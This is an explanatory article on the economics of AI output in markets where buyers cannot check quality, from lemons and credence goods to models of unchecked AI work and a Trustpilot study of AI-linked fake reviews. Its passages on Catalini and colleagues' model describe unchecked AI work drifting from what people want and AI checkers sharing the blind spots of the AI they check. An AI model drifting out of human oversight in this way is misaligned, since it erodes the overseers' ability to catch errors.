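# AI adoption in markets where buyers cannot check quality

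## How sellers choose when buyers cannot check quality

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, music, computer code and advice on request. It has made all of these very cheap to produce, but checking them still requires someone to read the article, run the program, look up the court decisions in the legal brief or ask a doctor about the diet plan. The time or money it takes to find out whether a piece of output is good is called verification cost.

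Buyers often don't check quality, sometimes because checking costs more than the purchase and sometimes because they wouldn't know how. Economists have studied markets like this since about 1970, and their findings about used cars, doctors and job applicants apply quite directly to a seller deciding whether to use AI and whether to review its output.

### Search, experience and credence goods

How much a buyer can check depends on what is for sale. In 1970 the economist Phillip Nelson separated qualities that buyers can judge by inspection before paying from qualities they discover later. He later gave two examples in *Advertising as Information*. A shopper can see the style of a dress in the store, but has to buy a brand of canned tuna to learn how it tastes.

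Buyers can see the quality of a search good before paying, and a stock picture is a very clear example. They learn the quality of an experience good only by using it, as with a novel that starts well and ends terribly. Sellers can therefore get away with more when they sell experience goods. A shopper who reads an exaggerated advertisement for a dress can see the exaggeration in the store and decide not to buy the dress. A tuna seller gets the first sale even if the advertisement exaggerates, and in Nelson's account the buyer's main power is to refuse a second one.

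Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added a class called credence goods, whose quality or necessity the buyer may be unable to judge even after use. Refusing a second purchase may not help much with these goods, because the buyer may never learn that anything went wrong. Medical advice, legal advice and car repair are the usual examples. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) describes a garage that replaces a car's whole engine when it needs only a small adjustment. The car runs perfectly afterward, and the owner does not know that the cheaper repair would have worked just as well.

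Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011) note in *The Economics of Credence Goods* that some economists also use "credence goods" for products like organic food, where shoppers know what they want but can't see whether they got it. AI output raises both problems. A reader of AI-written health tips may not know whether she needed the supplement they recommended, and a client who paid for a consultant's own analysis may not know that a chatbot wrote it.

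A good can also be a credence good for one buyer and not for another. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. Doctors may be healthier or more wary of surgery, so overselling may not explain the whole gap. But we would expect such a gap if surgeons found it harder to sell an unnecessary operation to someone who could tell it was unnecessary.

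### How bad goods drive out good ones

Suppose a good item is worth $100 to a buyer and costs its seller $70 to supply, while a bad item is worth $20 and costs almost nothing to supply. Buyers can't tell them apart, but they know roughly what share are good. If 80% are good, the average item is worth 0.8 × $100 + 0.2 × $20 = $84, so buyers pay $84. At that price, sellers of good items make $14 per item and have reason to keep selling, while sellers of bad items make almost $84.

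If the share of good items falls to half, the average item is worth $60. Buyers won't pay more than that, so good sellers can't cover their $70 cost and leave. Buyers realize this, and the price drops to $20, which is what the remaining items are worth. The average item is worth exactly $70 when 62.5% of items are good, so good sellers leave if the share falls below that.

Adverse selection occurs when good sellers leave a market because buyers cannot tell quality apart and so pay only for the average. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) set out the idea with used cars, a lemon being American slang for a defective one. *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper for the Nobel prize that Akerlof shared, states that good sellers leave when a good item is worth more to them than the average item is to buyers.

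A modest increase in bad items can make selling good ones unprofitable. If a market has 80 good items and 20 bad ones, adding 28 bad items lowers the good share to 80 out of 128, or 62.5%, where good sellers just break even. With one more bad item, they lose money on every sale. The new sellers don't have to outcompete or copy the good ones. They only have to lower the average quality, which is easy with a tool that produces plausible items for a dollar apiece. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) applies the same logic to skilled human producers who sell alongside cheap AI work.

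Akerlof also showed that a market can shut down entirely instead of just filling with bad cars. In his example, car quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2. Owners value each car at its quality, and buyers value it at one and a half times that, so every car should be sold. But buyers cannot check quality, and at a price of 1, only owners of cars below 1 want to sell. The average car on offer then has quality 0.5 and is worth only 0.75 to a buyer, so nobody buys. At any price, the cars on offer are worth on average at most three quarters of that price to buyers, so no cars are sold. Akerlof concluded that "dishonest dealings tend to drive honest dealings out of the market", and he counted the lost honest business as a cost of dishonesty, in addition to the losses of cheated buyers.

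None of this follows from hidden quality alone. At 80% good items the market survives, and buyers get what they pay for on average.

### Cutting effort and proving quality

In Akerlof's used-car market, owners choose whether to sell but not how good their cars are. Writers, programmers and consultants choose both, which allows moral hazard, where a seller cuts effort because the buyer cannot observe it. A seller who gets $84 whatever he delivers keeps $14 if he does careful work and $83 if he delivers something that cost him $1. Careful work would raise the average quality in the market only slightly, and the benefit would go to all the other sellers through a slightly higher price. Buyers used to have some protection because rushed human work often looks rushed, but an AI draft that nobody has read usually looks finished.

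Good sellers can sometimes solve this problem by sending a signal, a costly act that reveals quality because it costs good sellers less than bad ones. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) illustrates this with education. Suppose less able workers produce 1 and able workers produce 2, and each unit of schooling costs able workers 0.5 and the others 1. An employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of schooling and 1 to everyone else. Meeting that requirement raises a worker's wage by 1 but costs able workers 0.75 and the others 1.5, so only able workers go to school. The employer can then tell the two groups apart, even if school taught them nothing. Any requirement between 1 and 2 units would also work. But if a tool cut the less able workers' cost to 0.5 as well, everyone would meet the requirement. The employer would learn nothing from a diploma, and the wage for having one would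 fall to what the average worker produces. A polished cover letter can stop working as a signal in the same way once software can write it.

### What can stand in for the buyer's own check

Buyers who can't check for themselves can sometimes rely on certification, liability or reputation.

In certification, a third party attests that the output is good, as with a medical licence. Akerlof listed licences and diplomas among the institutions that arise when quality is hidden. Certification mostly shifts the buyer's problem, because the buyer now has to trust the certifier. *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, by Dranove and Jin, treats the accuracy of certifiers as one of the main open questions in the field.

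Liability is a penalty for bad output, such as a refund, damages or a fine. It requires somebody to prove that the output was bad. Kerschbamer and Sutter (2017), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, give the example of a patient with a chronic headache, who knows whether the treatment worked but would struggle to prove it in court. Economists who study credence goods consider liability alongside treatment verifiability, which is the buyer's ability to see which service was delivered, though not whether it was needed. A customer who asks a mechanic for the old part gets some verifiability, but Kerschbamer and Sutter point out that the mechanic could hand over a worn part from another car. In Dulleck and colleagues' laboratory markets, liability did far more than verifiability to make trade efficient.

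Reputation is a record of past sales, and brand names work this way. Akerlof used them to explain why chain restaurants in America sit beside highways, where travellers don't know the local places and pick a name they know. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, studied the case where buyers have no court to go to and can only threaten to take their business elsewhere. That threat works only if the future business is worth something to the seller. In the example above, cheating brings in an extra $69 once and each honest sale earns $14, so the seller has to expect to lose about five later sales before honesty is more profitable. If competition had pushed the price down to $70, he would have no profit to lose and the threat would not work. It also doesn't work against a seller who can easily open a new account under another name.

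Making verification cheaper does not always help buyers. Kim (2025), in *Trust, but Verify*, models a customer who can pay to verify an expert's recommendation. When checking is prohibitively expensive, she gets no net gain because she wastefully turns down advice she can't trust. When checking is free, she also gets no net gain because the expert sets prices that capture all the value. She does better when the cost of checking is between these extremes.

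### A seller's three options

Now put an AI tool in front of a seller who has one item to deliver. He can do careful human work, which costs him $50. He can deliver checked AI output, meaning AI output that he has tested or corrected first. That costs $1 for the AI plus his own verification cost, *v*. Or he can deliver unchecked AI output, which nobody has tested for quality. That costs $1 plus the penalty he should expect, and the expected penalty is

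*b* × *q* × *L*

where *b* is the share of the output that is bad, *q* is the chance that someone detects a bad item, and *L* is what the seller loses if they do. *L* can be a refund, a fine or the customers who never come back.

All figures here are illustrative. The example assumes that 40% of raw AI output is bad (*b* = 0.4) and compares code that comes with tests, a page of health tips and a legal brief.

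| | Testable code | Health tips | Legal brief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller's verification cost (*v*) | $5 | $45 | $45 |
| Chance of detection (*q*) | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.6 |
| Loss if detected (*L*) | $200 | $200 | $2,000 |
| Careful human work | $50 | $50 | $50 |
| Checked AI output | $6 | $46 | $46 |
| Unchecked AI output | $41 | $2.60 | $481 |

The seller checks the code because he can do it easily by running it, and a customer who gets broken code has a decent chance of noticing. The brief takes more work to check, since someone has to look up every case it cites, but the seller checks it too because an opposing lawyer will read it and has every reason to look for mistakes. The health tips take as much work to check as the brief, but almost nobody who follows a bad tip will ever trace the result back to it. The seller sends the tips out unread, and 40% of those his readers get are bad.

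AI is the cheapest option in all three markets. What differs is whether anyone checks it.

Both AI options include the $1, so a seller who uses AI checks the output only when *v* is less than *b* × *q* × *L*. The seller would check the health tips only if the chance of detection rose from 2% to above 56%, or the loss rose from $200 to above $5,625. The lawyer would still check the brief if the chance of detection fell to 6%. Human work is the seller's best choice only if the cost of checking and the expected penalty are both more than $49. This describes a job where verifying the AI's answer takes about as long as doing the work, and where mistakes are expensive.

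Better AI can lead sellers to check less. If the share of bad output fell below 5%, the expected penalty on the code would drop below $5 and the seller would stop testing it. Customers who used to get tested code would then get untested code, a few percent of which would be bad.

The sums treat checking as all or nothing, whereas in *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) and *Agentic AI and Hallucinations* (2025), both formal models, people choose how much checking to do. The sums also leave out errors that a check misses, differences in the price buyers pay, and bad human work, which makes human work look better than it is.

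They also leave out conscience, and there is some evidence on how much it matters. Kerschbamer and Sutter describe a field experiment in Athens in which researchers posing as passengers took 348 taxi rides. In groups of three, they each asked for the same route at nearly the same time. One acted like a local, one said in Greek that he didn't know the city, and one said the same in English. Drivers took the two strangers on longer detours than the local, and overcharged the English speakers on 23% of rides and the Greek-speaking strangers on 6%. Sellers do exploit ignorance when they spot it, but 77% of the English speakers paid the correct fare for the route they took, even though the ride was a one-off deal and the driver kept any extra money. A seller who would never cheat a passenger in person may have fewer qualms about posting a thousand unread web pages, but the experiment didn't test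 that.

### Two claims to test separately

People who worry about AI in these markets tend to treat two claims as one. The growth claim is that AI use grows fastest where buyers cannot check output. The quality claim is that the AI output that spreads in those markets is disproportionately poor or deceptive.

The calculations above support the quality claim better than the growth claim. Bad output reaches customers only in the market where nobody checks. The growth claim depends on how much a seller saves by switching from human work to the cheapest AI option, which is $47.40 on the health tips, $44 on the code and $4 on the brief. The saving is largest in the market without checks, but it is only slightly larger than the saving on code, which is the easiest of the three to check. If savings drive adoption, AI should spread quickly through both health tips and code, and slowly through work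 that is both expensive to check and risky to get wrong. A fast rise in AI use would then be very weak evidence about whether buyers can judge what they are getting.

The growth and quality claims also need different evidence. Testing the growth claim requires comparing how fast AI use rises in markets where quality is easy to check and in markets where it is hard. Testing the quality claim requires measuring how good the AI output in a market is, preferably against the human work sold beside it. A website could fill up with AI-written articles in a year, and they could be no worse than the hurried human ones they replaced.

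## Formal models of unchecked AI output

A seller who doesn't check AI output keeps the savings, while customers bear the bad results. In 2025 and 2026, researchers built several models of what happens when sellers across a market do this. Most of the models predict a lot of poor output, though for different reasons. In some, cheap AI can leave buyers better off.

### Tasks that are cheap to do and expensive to check

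The most ambitious model covers an entire economy. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, give every task two costs. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most tasks.) In slightly simplified notation, they are

cost to automate = *H* / (*K* × *N*)

cost to verify = *w* × *t* / *S*

In the cost to automate, *H* is the amount of information needed to do the task well, *K* is computing power, and *N* is the stock of public and private knowledge the AI can use. Doubling *K* halves the cost.

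The cost to verify depends on the checker's hourly wage *w*, the time *t* a mistake takes to show, and the checker's experience *S*. With a wage of $100 and an *S* of 1, checking costs $5 if a mistake shows within three minutes, as when a program crashes, and $4,000 if it takes 40 hours. The model counts all 40 hours, even though the checker doesn't spend them all reading, because she is responsible for the result until a mistake would show. More computing power doesn't shorten that wait.

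A firm uses AI on a task when the cost to automate is below the wage it would pay a person. Somebody checks the result only when the cost to verify is below the verification budget, the most the firm will pay for a check. For a single seller, that budget is the penalty he expects if he skips the check. Together the two conditions sort all work into four regimes:

| | Checking is affordable | Checking is too expensive |
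|---|---|---|
| **AI is cheaper than a worker** | Safe industrial zone, such as code that comes with tests | Runaway risk zone, such as corporate strategy |
| **AI costs more than a worker** | Human artisan zone, such as fixing a leaking pipe | Pure tacit zone, such as mentoring a young scientist |

The problem arises in the runaway risk zone, where AI can do a task but checking the result costs too much. For example, an AI's business strategy can look excellent every quarter and fail years later, and few firms would pay someone to vouch for it for that long.

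Catalini and colleagues track the danger with a "measurability gap", which is the share of tasks that AI can do cheaply minus the share that people can afford to check. It can mislead. Take ten tasks, with four in the safe zone and two in each of the others. AI can do six of them cheaply and people can afford to check six, so the gap is zero, yet two of the six AI tasks go unchecked. The paper acknowledges this and points to the unchecked tasks as the real source of risk. But its equation for alignment, meaning how far AI work matches what people want, still uses the gap. In the long run,

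alignment = *T* / (*T* + *η* × gap)

where *T* is the share of human time that goes into oversight and *η* is how quickly unchecked AI strays. In the ten-task economy alignment would stay perfect, even though a third of the AI's work went unchecked. And if the gap is 0.4 and *T* is 0.1, alignment settles at 20% when *η* is 1 and at 71% when *η* is 0.1. So the forecast depends heavily on *η*, and the paper offers no estimate of it.

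The model gives the growth claim less support than it first seems to. Catalini and colleagues note that the first AI products to catch on made chat, images and short pieces of code, which people can check in seconds. They also predict that competition will push firms into work that nobody can afford to check. Both could be true if tasks that are easy to check are also easier to automate, since checking and automation both need a clear measure of success. AI would then spread through checkable work first and reach the rest as computing power grew. But nothing in the equations ties *H* to *t*, so that order is an extra assumption. The model's rule for using AI compares its cost with a wage and does not include checking. In this model, then, being unable to check output neither speeds up nor slows adoption.

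Checking may also get more expensive over time, because AI can take over the entry-level work that trains future checkers. If practice falls by half, experience eventually falls by half too, and the cost of checking doubles. However, Catalini and colleagues also consider the case where pay rises faster than experience. If a checker with twice the experience charges 2.8 times as much, she works twice as fast, but each check costs 40% more. By the same formula, losing experienced checkers would then make checking cheaper, unless scarcity pushed up the pay of those who remained.

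### Why unchecked work can pay

Suppose a firm has AI do 1,000 jobs and checks 600 of them. The model puts the number of bad jobs that get out at

*X* = (1 − *τ*) × (1 − *s*) × *L*

where *L* is the number of jobs, *s* is the share that the firm checks, and *τ* is alignment. If *τ* is 0.9, then *X* is 0.1 × 0.4 × 1,000, or 40 bad jobs. If each does $100 of damage, the total is $4,000. Checking the other 400 jobs at $2.50 apiece would cost $1,000, which is clearly worthwhile for society. But if the firm pays for only a tenth of the damage, it saves $1,000 by not checking and loses $400.

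The other $3,600 falls on customers and strangers. This is an externality, a cost that someone imposes on others without paying for it. Catalini and colleagues call it the "Trojan Horse" externality because the bad work looks good when it arrives. Their main remedy is liability. If the firm above had to pay for more than a quarter of the damage, it would check everything. They also argue that one firm's checking produces tools and precedents that its rivals can use for free, so firms have another reason to check too little.

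Catalini and colleagues conclude that checking budgets collapse without liability, but they derive this from a simplified version of the firm's problem that counts the costs of checking and liability and leaves out revenue. In the firm's full profit equation, only checked work adds to revenue, so a firm with no liability would still have a reason to check, because checking turns worthless work into work it can sell. Leaving out revenue is reasonable only if customers pay the same for checked and unchecked work. The collapse should therefore happen only in markets where buyers can't tell the two apart.

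Firms could also use AI to do the checking. If an AI gets 10% of jobs wrong and an independent checker misses a tenth of those errors, 1% of jobs go out wrong. If the checker has the same blind spots as the AI that did the work, the full 10% go out wrong, and the firm thinks it has checked everything. Catalini and colleagues assume that these blind spots overlap heavily. The overlap probably varies a lot with which system checks which.

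### Content that earns money from views

Advertising pays for much of the web, so a producer can earn money from an article before any reader has judged it. Zhang and Zhang (2025), in *The Economics of Information Pollution in the Age of AI*, model this kind of market as a game between a platform, producers and consumers. In their model, high-quality content is accurate and takes expertise to make, while low-quality content is easy to make, may be false or misleading, and harms its readers.

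The platform moves first, deciding how strongly to promote each kind of content and how much low-quality content to remove. It earns a share of the advertising revenue on whatever remains. This setup alone gives the platform no reason to remove anything, because moderation costs money and removes content that brings in revenue. Zhang and Zhang's computer simulation adds users who leave when they lose trust, which gives the platform a reason to moderate.

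Producers then choose what to make. The key assumption is that AI can replace skilled workers in making low-quality content, but can only assist them in making high-quality content. Zhang and Zhang cite industry reports that the price of using generative AI fell by more than 90% in two years. With the values in their simulation, a 90% fall would cut the cost of low-quality content by 88% and the cost of high-quality content by 40%. The larger saving gives producers much more reason to make low-quality content. Part of the difference in savings comes from a further assumption that low-quality content relies more on AI to begin with.

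Consumers move last. Each sees a noisy signal of quality and decides whether to pay to learn the true quality, which costs some consumers less than others. For example, a reader might think an article is equally likely to be good or bad, and stand to lose $4 by trusting a bad one. A reliable check is worth $2 to her, so she checks if it costs less than that. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* adds that checks differ in how well they work. If AI made bad articles so polished that her check caught only one in ten, the check would be worth 20 cents, and she would stop checking if it cost more than that, even though the cost had not changed.

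Zhang and Zhang find three market failures here and propose a policy for each:

- Producers don't pay for the harm that bad content does to readers and to public trust. A tax on low-quality content would make them pay.
- Platforms promote whatever brings in revenue. A legal duty to weigh their users' interests would restrain them.
- Readers who check make the quality signal more accurate for everybody, but nobody rewards them for it, so they check too little. Compulsory labels that state where content came from would make the signal more accurate without them.

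The tax seems the least workable of these. A government would have to identify low-quality content before taxing it, and if it could do that cheaply, it could publish a list of that content instead.

Zhang and Zhang's simulation has 100 producers and 300 consumers. Low-quality content takes up 57% of consumers' attention when AI is expensive and 95% when it is cheap. Combining policies raises total welfare the most, by 2.3%, but only lowers low-quality content's share of attention from 77% to 75%. Making it easier for consumers to check quality lowers that share to 61% on its own. The simulated "tax" is a larger cut of revenue for the platform, which affects careful and careless producers alike, rather than a tax on bad content. Zhang and Zhang acknowledge that they did not estimate their parameters from real data, so the simulation shows that the mechanism could work but not how strong it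 is.

### Clutter and middling tools

Poor content can also hurt people it doesn't fool, because they have to search through it. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock*, gave every consumer a clutter cost of

*β* × ln(1 + *η* × *D*)

where *D* is the amount of AI content in the market, *η* is a scaling factor (unrelated to the *η* above), and *β* is how much clutter bothers people. If *η* × *D* is 1, the cost is 0.35 when *β* is 0.5 and 1.73 when *β* is 2.5. Someone who would otherwise get a benefit of 1 from buying a good novel still buys it in the first case and gives up in the second.

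Everyone in this model judges quality correctly, so deception plays no part. Cheap AI takes over the low end of the market, up to the highest quality it can produce. The best human creators stay above that limit, while those whose work was only slightly better than the AI's switch to AI or leave the market. Total welfare keeps rising as AI spreads when *β* is 0.5, but falls sharply with further AI content when *β* is 2.5 or more.

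In March 2026 the University of Florida, in *"AI slop" hurts consumers and creators*, reported on a model by Tianxin Zou, Zijun Shi and Yue Wu that varies the quality of AI tools from poor to expert level. In the model, middling tools let novices post so much barely acceptable work that it crowds a platform's recommendations, and consumers struggle to find anything good while professionals struggle to find an audience. Once the tools are good enough, consumers see better content and professionals can use AI to improve their own work, so both groups can gain.

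Markets may pass that low point at different times, and buyers may pass it before professionals do. Goldberg and Lam (2025) found that AI sellers raised the quality and variety of creative goods while crowding out work that people made without AI.

Zou, a marketing professor, said the problem would go away if consumers could clearly identify professionals' work. That makes sense for videos, where the difficulty is finding the good ones. This would help less with credence goods such as medical or legal advice.

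### Cheap content that people want

Zhang and Zhang's pollution model defines low-quality content as harmful, so more of it is bad for readers by definition. Kommers, Duede and colleagues (2026) dispute this approach in *Why Slop Matters*. They ask why "slop", the common name for cheap AI content, keeps spreading if it has so little value, and answer that people want more content than humans can supply, especially for audiences too small to pay a human creator.

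A bedtime story about one particular child and her dog might be worth $5 to her parents, but a writer would charge $100, so nobody writes it. An AI can produce it for $1. The story may be mediocre, but the family gains and no writer loses a sale.

Kommers and colleagues also point out that critics have often been wrong about popular culture. In 1939 the art critic Clement Greenberg dismissed Norman Rockwell's pictures and the popular songs of Tin Pan Alley as kitsch. Rockwell now has his own museum, and many people call the songs the Great American Songbook.

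The argument is persuasive for the bedtime story but weaker for some of the other examples, such as employees who produce endless reports they don't believe in and dictators who generate propaganda. That content meets the sender's demand, but the reader never asked for it.

Sales figures don't show whether buyers of AI content know what they are getting. Suppose parents pay $3 for a story they know an AI wrote, and someone else pays $3 for an AI-written guide to edible mushrooms, believing that an expert wrote it. Nobody checked the guide, and it gets a poisonous species wrong. Each item costs $1 to make, and both sales count as growth in AI content.

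To distinguish cheap content that buyers want from cheap content that deceives them, a model needs both what the buyer thinks each item is worth and what it would be worth to her if she knew the truth. The content is wanted if the second value is above the price, and deceptive if only the first is. Researchers could measure the difference by telling some buyers the truth and counting how many still buy. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026) uses a similar design for AI systems, varying how much participants learn about the systems on sale. An experiment on content would need to reveal its quality separately from its origin, since some people will turn down a good story just because an AI wrote it.

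Whether a flood of cheap content is bad overall depends on the mix of wanted and deceptive items. If each wanted item leaves its buyer $2 better off and each deceptive one leaves its buyer $5 worse off, the flood does more good than harm as long as at least 72% of the items are wanted. Any harm from clutter raises the required share.

### Predictions that data can test

Catalini and colleagues' account implies that AI should reach easily checked work first and hard-to-check work later. The growth claim implies that hard-to-check markets should adopt AI first. Adoption figures for several markets over several years could show which is right.

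In the pollution model, the share of bad content rises as AI gets cheaper. Researchers could test this prediction by having people grade random samples of content from different years without knowing who or what produced each item. However, AI also improved as it got cheaper, which the model leaves out. A rise in quality would mean that something else outweighed the cost mechanism, but it would not refute that mechanism.

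The Florida model predicts that harm rises and then falls as tools improve. Detecting that pattern would take data from the same market across several generations of tools, because a comparison before and after a single AI release can't show both the rise and the fall.

Some of the numbers that decide these models' conclusions are measurable, but the models assume them:

| Unknown number | What depends on it | How to measure it |
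|---|---|---|
| How much clutter bothers consumers | Whether more AI content raises or lowers welfare | Experiments that vary the amount of AI content in people's feeds |
| How easily AI replaces skilled workers in good and bad content | How much more the cost of bad content falls | Publishers' staffing and output as AI prices fall |
| The share of the damage that firms pay for | Whether checking is worth it to them | Refunds, fines and insurance claims, set against estimates of total harm |
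| How steeply pay rises with experience | Whether losing experts makes checking more expensive | Wage data for people who review others' work |

The speed at which unchecked AI strays from what people want seems much harder to measure. Catalini and colleagues model alignment as a number between 0 and 1 for the whole economy, but do not specify how to calculate it from anything observable.

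## Online reviews: verified and unverified reviews on Trustpilot

Online reviews are one of the few areas where researchers have compared what people post just before and just after AI got cheaper or better. They are also the most common substitute for checking quality oneself. *Five Stars Only* (Osborne, 2026) cites studies in which reviews strongly influenced the decisions of about 70% of consumers. After a sharp rise in web shops posing as local retailers, Ireland's consumer regulator advised people to look businesses up on independent sites such as Trustpilot (NewsIreland.EU, *Trustpilot removes 7.8 million fake reviews*, 2026).

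Reviews make a seller's reputation matter even when no customer comes back. A plumber who overcharges a traveler loses no repeat business from her, but he may lose other customers who read her review.

But the reader can't check the review either. She can't tell whether the reviewer ever hired the plumber, and she may not find out later. If she hires him and he does a bad job, she learns something about him, but not whether the glowing review was fake or came from a customer who got lucky. So the review is itself a kind of credence good, and sellers have a reason to forge it.

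### What fake reviews did before generative AI

Three well-known studies measured that reason using data from before ChatGPT, when people had to write fake reviews by hand.

Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier (2014), in *Promotional Reviews*, compared reviews of the same hotels on two travel sites. On Expedia only people who had booked a room could post, while on TripAdvisor anyone could. Independent hotels with small owners had the most to gain from faking reviews and no chain brand to protect. These hotels had more positive reviews on TripAdvisor than on Expedia, and their neighbours had more negative reviews on TripAdvisor than on Expedia.

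Luca and Zervas (2016), in *Fake It Till You Make It*, studied restaurant reviews on Yelp, whose software had filtered out about 16% of them as suspicious. Restaurants with few reviews, or with recent bad ones, were more likely to have suspicious positive reviews. Restaurants received more suspicious negative reviews when competition increased.

He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio (2022), in *The Market for Fake Reviews*, followed Amazon sellers who recruited reviewers in private Facebook groups. The reviewers bought the product, left a five-star review and got their money back. Ratings and sales rose for a short time. When the sellers stopped buying reviews, ratings fell and the share of one-star reviews went up, which suggests that most of these products were poor and that, in this market at least, sellers of poor products were more likely to buy reviews.

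Faking praise for yourself and faking complaints about a rival are not equally profitable. Suppose a fake complaint drives 100 customers away from a rival. If the attacker is the only other business in town, it gets most of them. If it is one of 20 others and the customers spread out evenly, it gets five, and the other 95 go to businesses that took no risk. Attacks should therefore be most common where a business has few close rivals, as with two hotels on the same street.

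### Reviews before and after AI improved

Lerman, Rigbi and Dover (2026), in *The Role of AI in Online Reviews*, used a similar comparison to look for AI use. They looked at how reviews changed when OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, cut the price of its models or released new ones, rather than trying to guess which reviews an AI had written. Forgers couldn't have known most of those dates far in advance, and OpenAI surely didn't choose them because of anything happening on Trustpilot.

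The data cover 13.8 million Trustpilot reviews of 136,750 companies from 2023 and 2024. Five-star reviews make up 72% of the total and one-star reviews 15%. About 60% of all reviews are verified, which means Trustpilot has linked them to a confirmed purchase or experience. Anyone can write an unverified review, so fake reviews should mostly be unverified. The verified reviews served as the control group.

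Lerman and colleagues found ten dates between March 2023 and December 2024. Four were price cuts, four were model releases and two were both. They compared the seven days before each date with the seven days after it, leaving out the day itself. That left 2.8 million reviews of 72,298 companies. The quantity they estimated is

effect = (change in unverified reviews) − (change in verified reviews)

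If the average unverified rating fell from 3.20 to 3.15 while the average verified rating fell from 4.30 to 4.28, the effect would be −0.05 − (−0.02), or −0.03 of a star. The subtraction removes anything that affects both groups equally. The full calculation also adjusts for differences between companies and between calendar weeks.

| | All ten dates | Price cuts only | Model releases only | Both at once |
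|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating (stars) | −0.017 | −0.005 | −0.032 | −0.011 |
| One-star share (percentage points) | +0.34 | −0.02 | +0.70 | +0.20 |
| Five-star share (percentage points) | −0.46 | −0.16 | −0.86 | −0.34 |

Ratings in unverified reviews fell slightly after these dates, while those in verified reviews barely changed. The difference is statistically significant for all ten dates together and for model releases, but not for price cuts or for the two dates that combined a cut with a release. The drop was largest three to five days after the date and then faded. In the week before, the two groups' ratings had moved in parallel, as the method requires.

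It makes sense that price cuts had no effect, because AI-written reviews cost so little. The average review is 33 words long, or about 45 tokens, the chunks of text that AI companies charge for. At OpenAI's March 2023 price of $0.002 per 1,000 tokens, a thousand reviews cost about 9 cents to write, too little to deter a serious forger. The main costs are opening accounts and getting past Trustpilot's filter, and better writing might help with the filter.

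One price cut, on 1 March 2023, coincided with a significant fall in ratings. But OpenAI also first let programmers use ChatGPT's model in their own software that day, so the event should arguably be counted as a release.

### Are firms attacking their rivals?

Lerman and colleagues suggest that firms are using AI to write bad reviews of competitors. They point out that fake praise exposes the firm it praises, that a convincing complaint takes more skill to write than simple praise, and that bad reviews influence buyers more than good ones. They acknowledge that they can't tell from their data who wrote the reviews or why.

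Trustpilot's filter could produce the same pattern. If a company has 100 unverified reviews, 40 with one star and 50 with five, a fake one-star review from a rival raises the one-star share to 40.6% and lowers the five-star share to 49.5%. If Trustpilot instead deletes a fake five-star review, the shares become 40.4% and 49.5%. The shares are almost the same whether a rival attacks an honest company or the filter correctly removes a fake review.

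Review counts can help distinguish attacks by rivals from deletions, because attacks add one-star reviews and deletions don't. After the ten dates, the number of unverified one-star reviews did not rise relative to verified ones, and if anything it fell slightly. This comparison isn't reliable, because the two counts were already drifting apart before the dates. Still, the lack of a relative increase makes it harder to believe that rivals posted extra complaints.

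Trustpilot's filter was also changing at the time. According to TechInformed's *Trustpilot tackles review bombing with AI*, Trustpilot's software removed 53% more reviews in 2024 than in 2023, and the company was using generative AI to help find them. All four dates with only a model release fell in 2024. A better model could have helped Trustpilot detect fake reviews as well as helping people write them.

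Lerman and colleagues think this explanation is less likely, because a platform probably reacts more slowly than a forger. The timing also supports their view, since a permanently better filter should keep deleting fake praise, but the fall in ratings faded within a week. After releases, they also found more days on which a company received between 20 and 99 unverified reviews, which looks more like a campaign than moderation. Such days are rare, though, and their share rose by only about 0.01 percentage points.

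Another problem is that verified and unverified reviews come from different people. Even before the release dates, unverified reviews of the same company were a full star lower. Companies can encourage happy customers to leave verified reviews, while angry customers tend to leave reviews without being asked. Anything that angers customers will therefore show up mostly in the unverified group, and subtracting the verified group won't remove it. For example, the window after the release of 18 December 2024 runs from 19 to 25 December, when people have late presents to complain about. The one-star share rose by 1.1 points in that window, one of the largest rises for any date, although it wasn't significant on its own.

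The releases are also odd candidates for a change in reviews. The clearest fall in ratings followed the September 2024 release of o1-mini, a model that OpenAI aimed mainly at mathematics and code. It cost 20 times as much per word of output as GPT-4o mini, which had come out two months earlier and could already write a good complaint. Lerman and colleagues excuse the mixed results on one date because the model released then couldn't write text. By that logic, they should also have expected little from the December model, which was built for live voice conversations.

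With only four releases, a coincidence in one or two of those weeks could produce the whole result. The study's margins of error allow for differences between its thousands of companies, but a site-wide event would affect thousands of them at once. A good test would be to rerun the calculation on hundreds of random dates and see how often an ordinary week produces a change this big.

The effect is also small. About 560,000 unverified reviews were posted in the ten weeks after the dates, and 0.34% of those is about 1,900 reviews, or 27 a day across 72,000 companies. Spread evenly, a change of 0.017 of a star would be too small to notice on a site where ratings average more than four, but it could seriously damage a few hundred targeted firms if it were concentrated on them.

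Some of the evidence points to targeting. Lerman and colleagues divided companies with at least 50 reviews into four equal groups by number of reviews. Ratings fell among companies with the fewest reviews (50 to 80) and the most (more than 431), but not in the two groups between. Small firms are easy targets because ten fake one-star reviews would lower a firm with 50 reviews from 4.5 stars to 3.9, while it would take a thousand to do the same to a firm with 5,000. The fall among the largest firms is harder to explain this way, though a rival might be content to win over a tiny fraction of a huge firm's customers. However, the share of one-star reviews did not rise significantly in any of the four groups.

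Lerman and colleagues call their estimates a lower bound on AI activity because Trustpilot had already deleted the fakes it caught and their method measures only the first week's response. This is correct if AI-written reviews caused the change, but if angry shoppers or a better filter caused it, the study does not establish any minimum level of AI activity.

The study is still the best available evidence on AI in a working review market, and AI-assisted attacks may well explain part of what it found. It gives little support to the growth claim, since the number of reviews didn't jump after AI improved. On the quality claim, it gives a hint that what AI added was deceptive, but it doesn't measure how much AI added.

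### Readers can't tell

Readers are poor at spotting AI-written reviews. In *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'*, Meng, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked people to distinguish genuine product reviews from ones written by a language model. People were right 50.8% of the time, about the same as guessing at random. Language models did no better, and some did worse.

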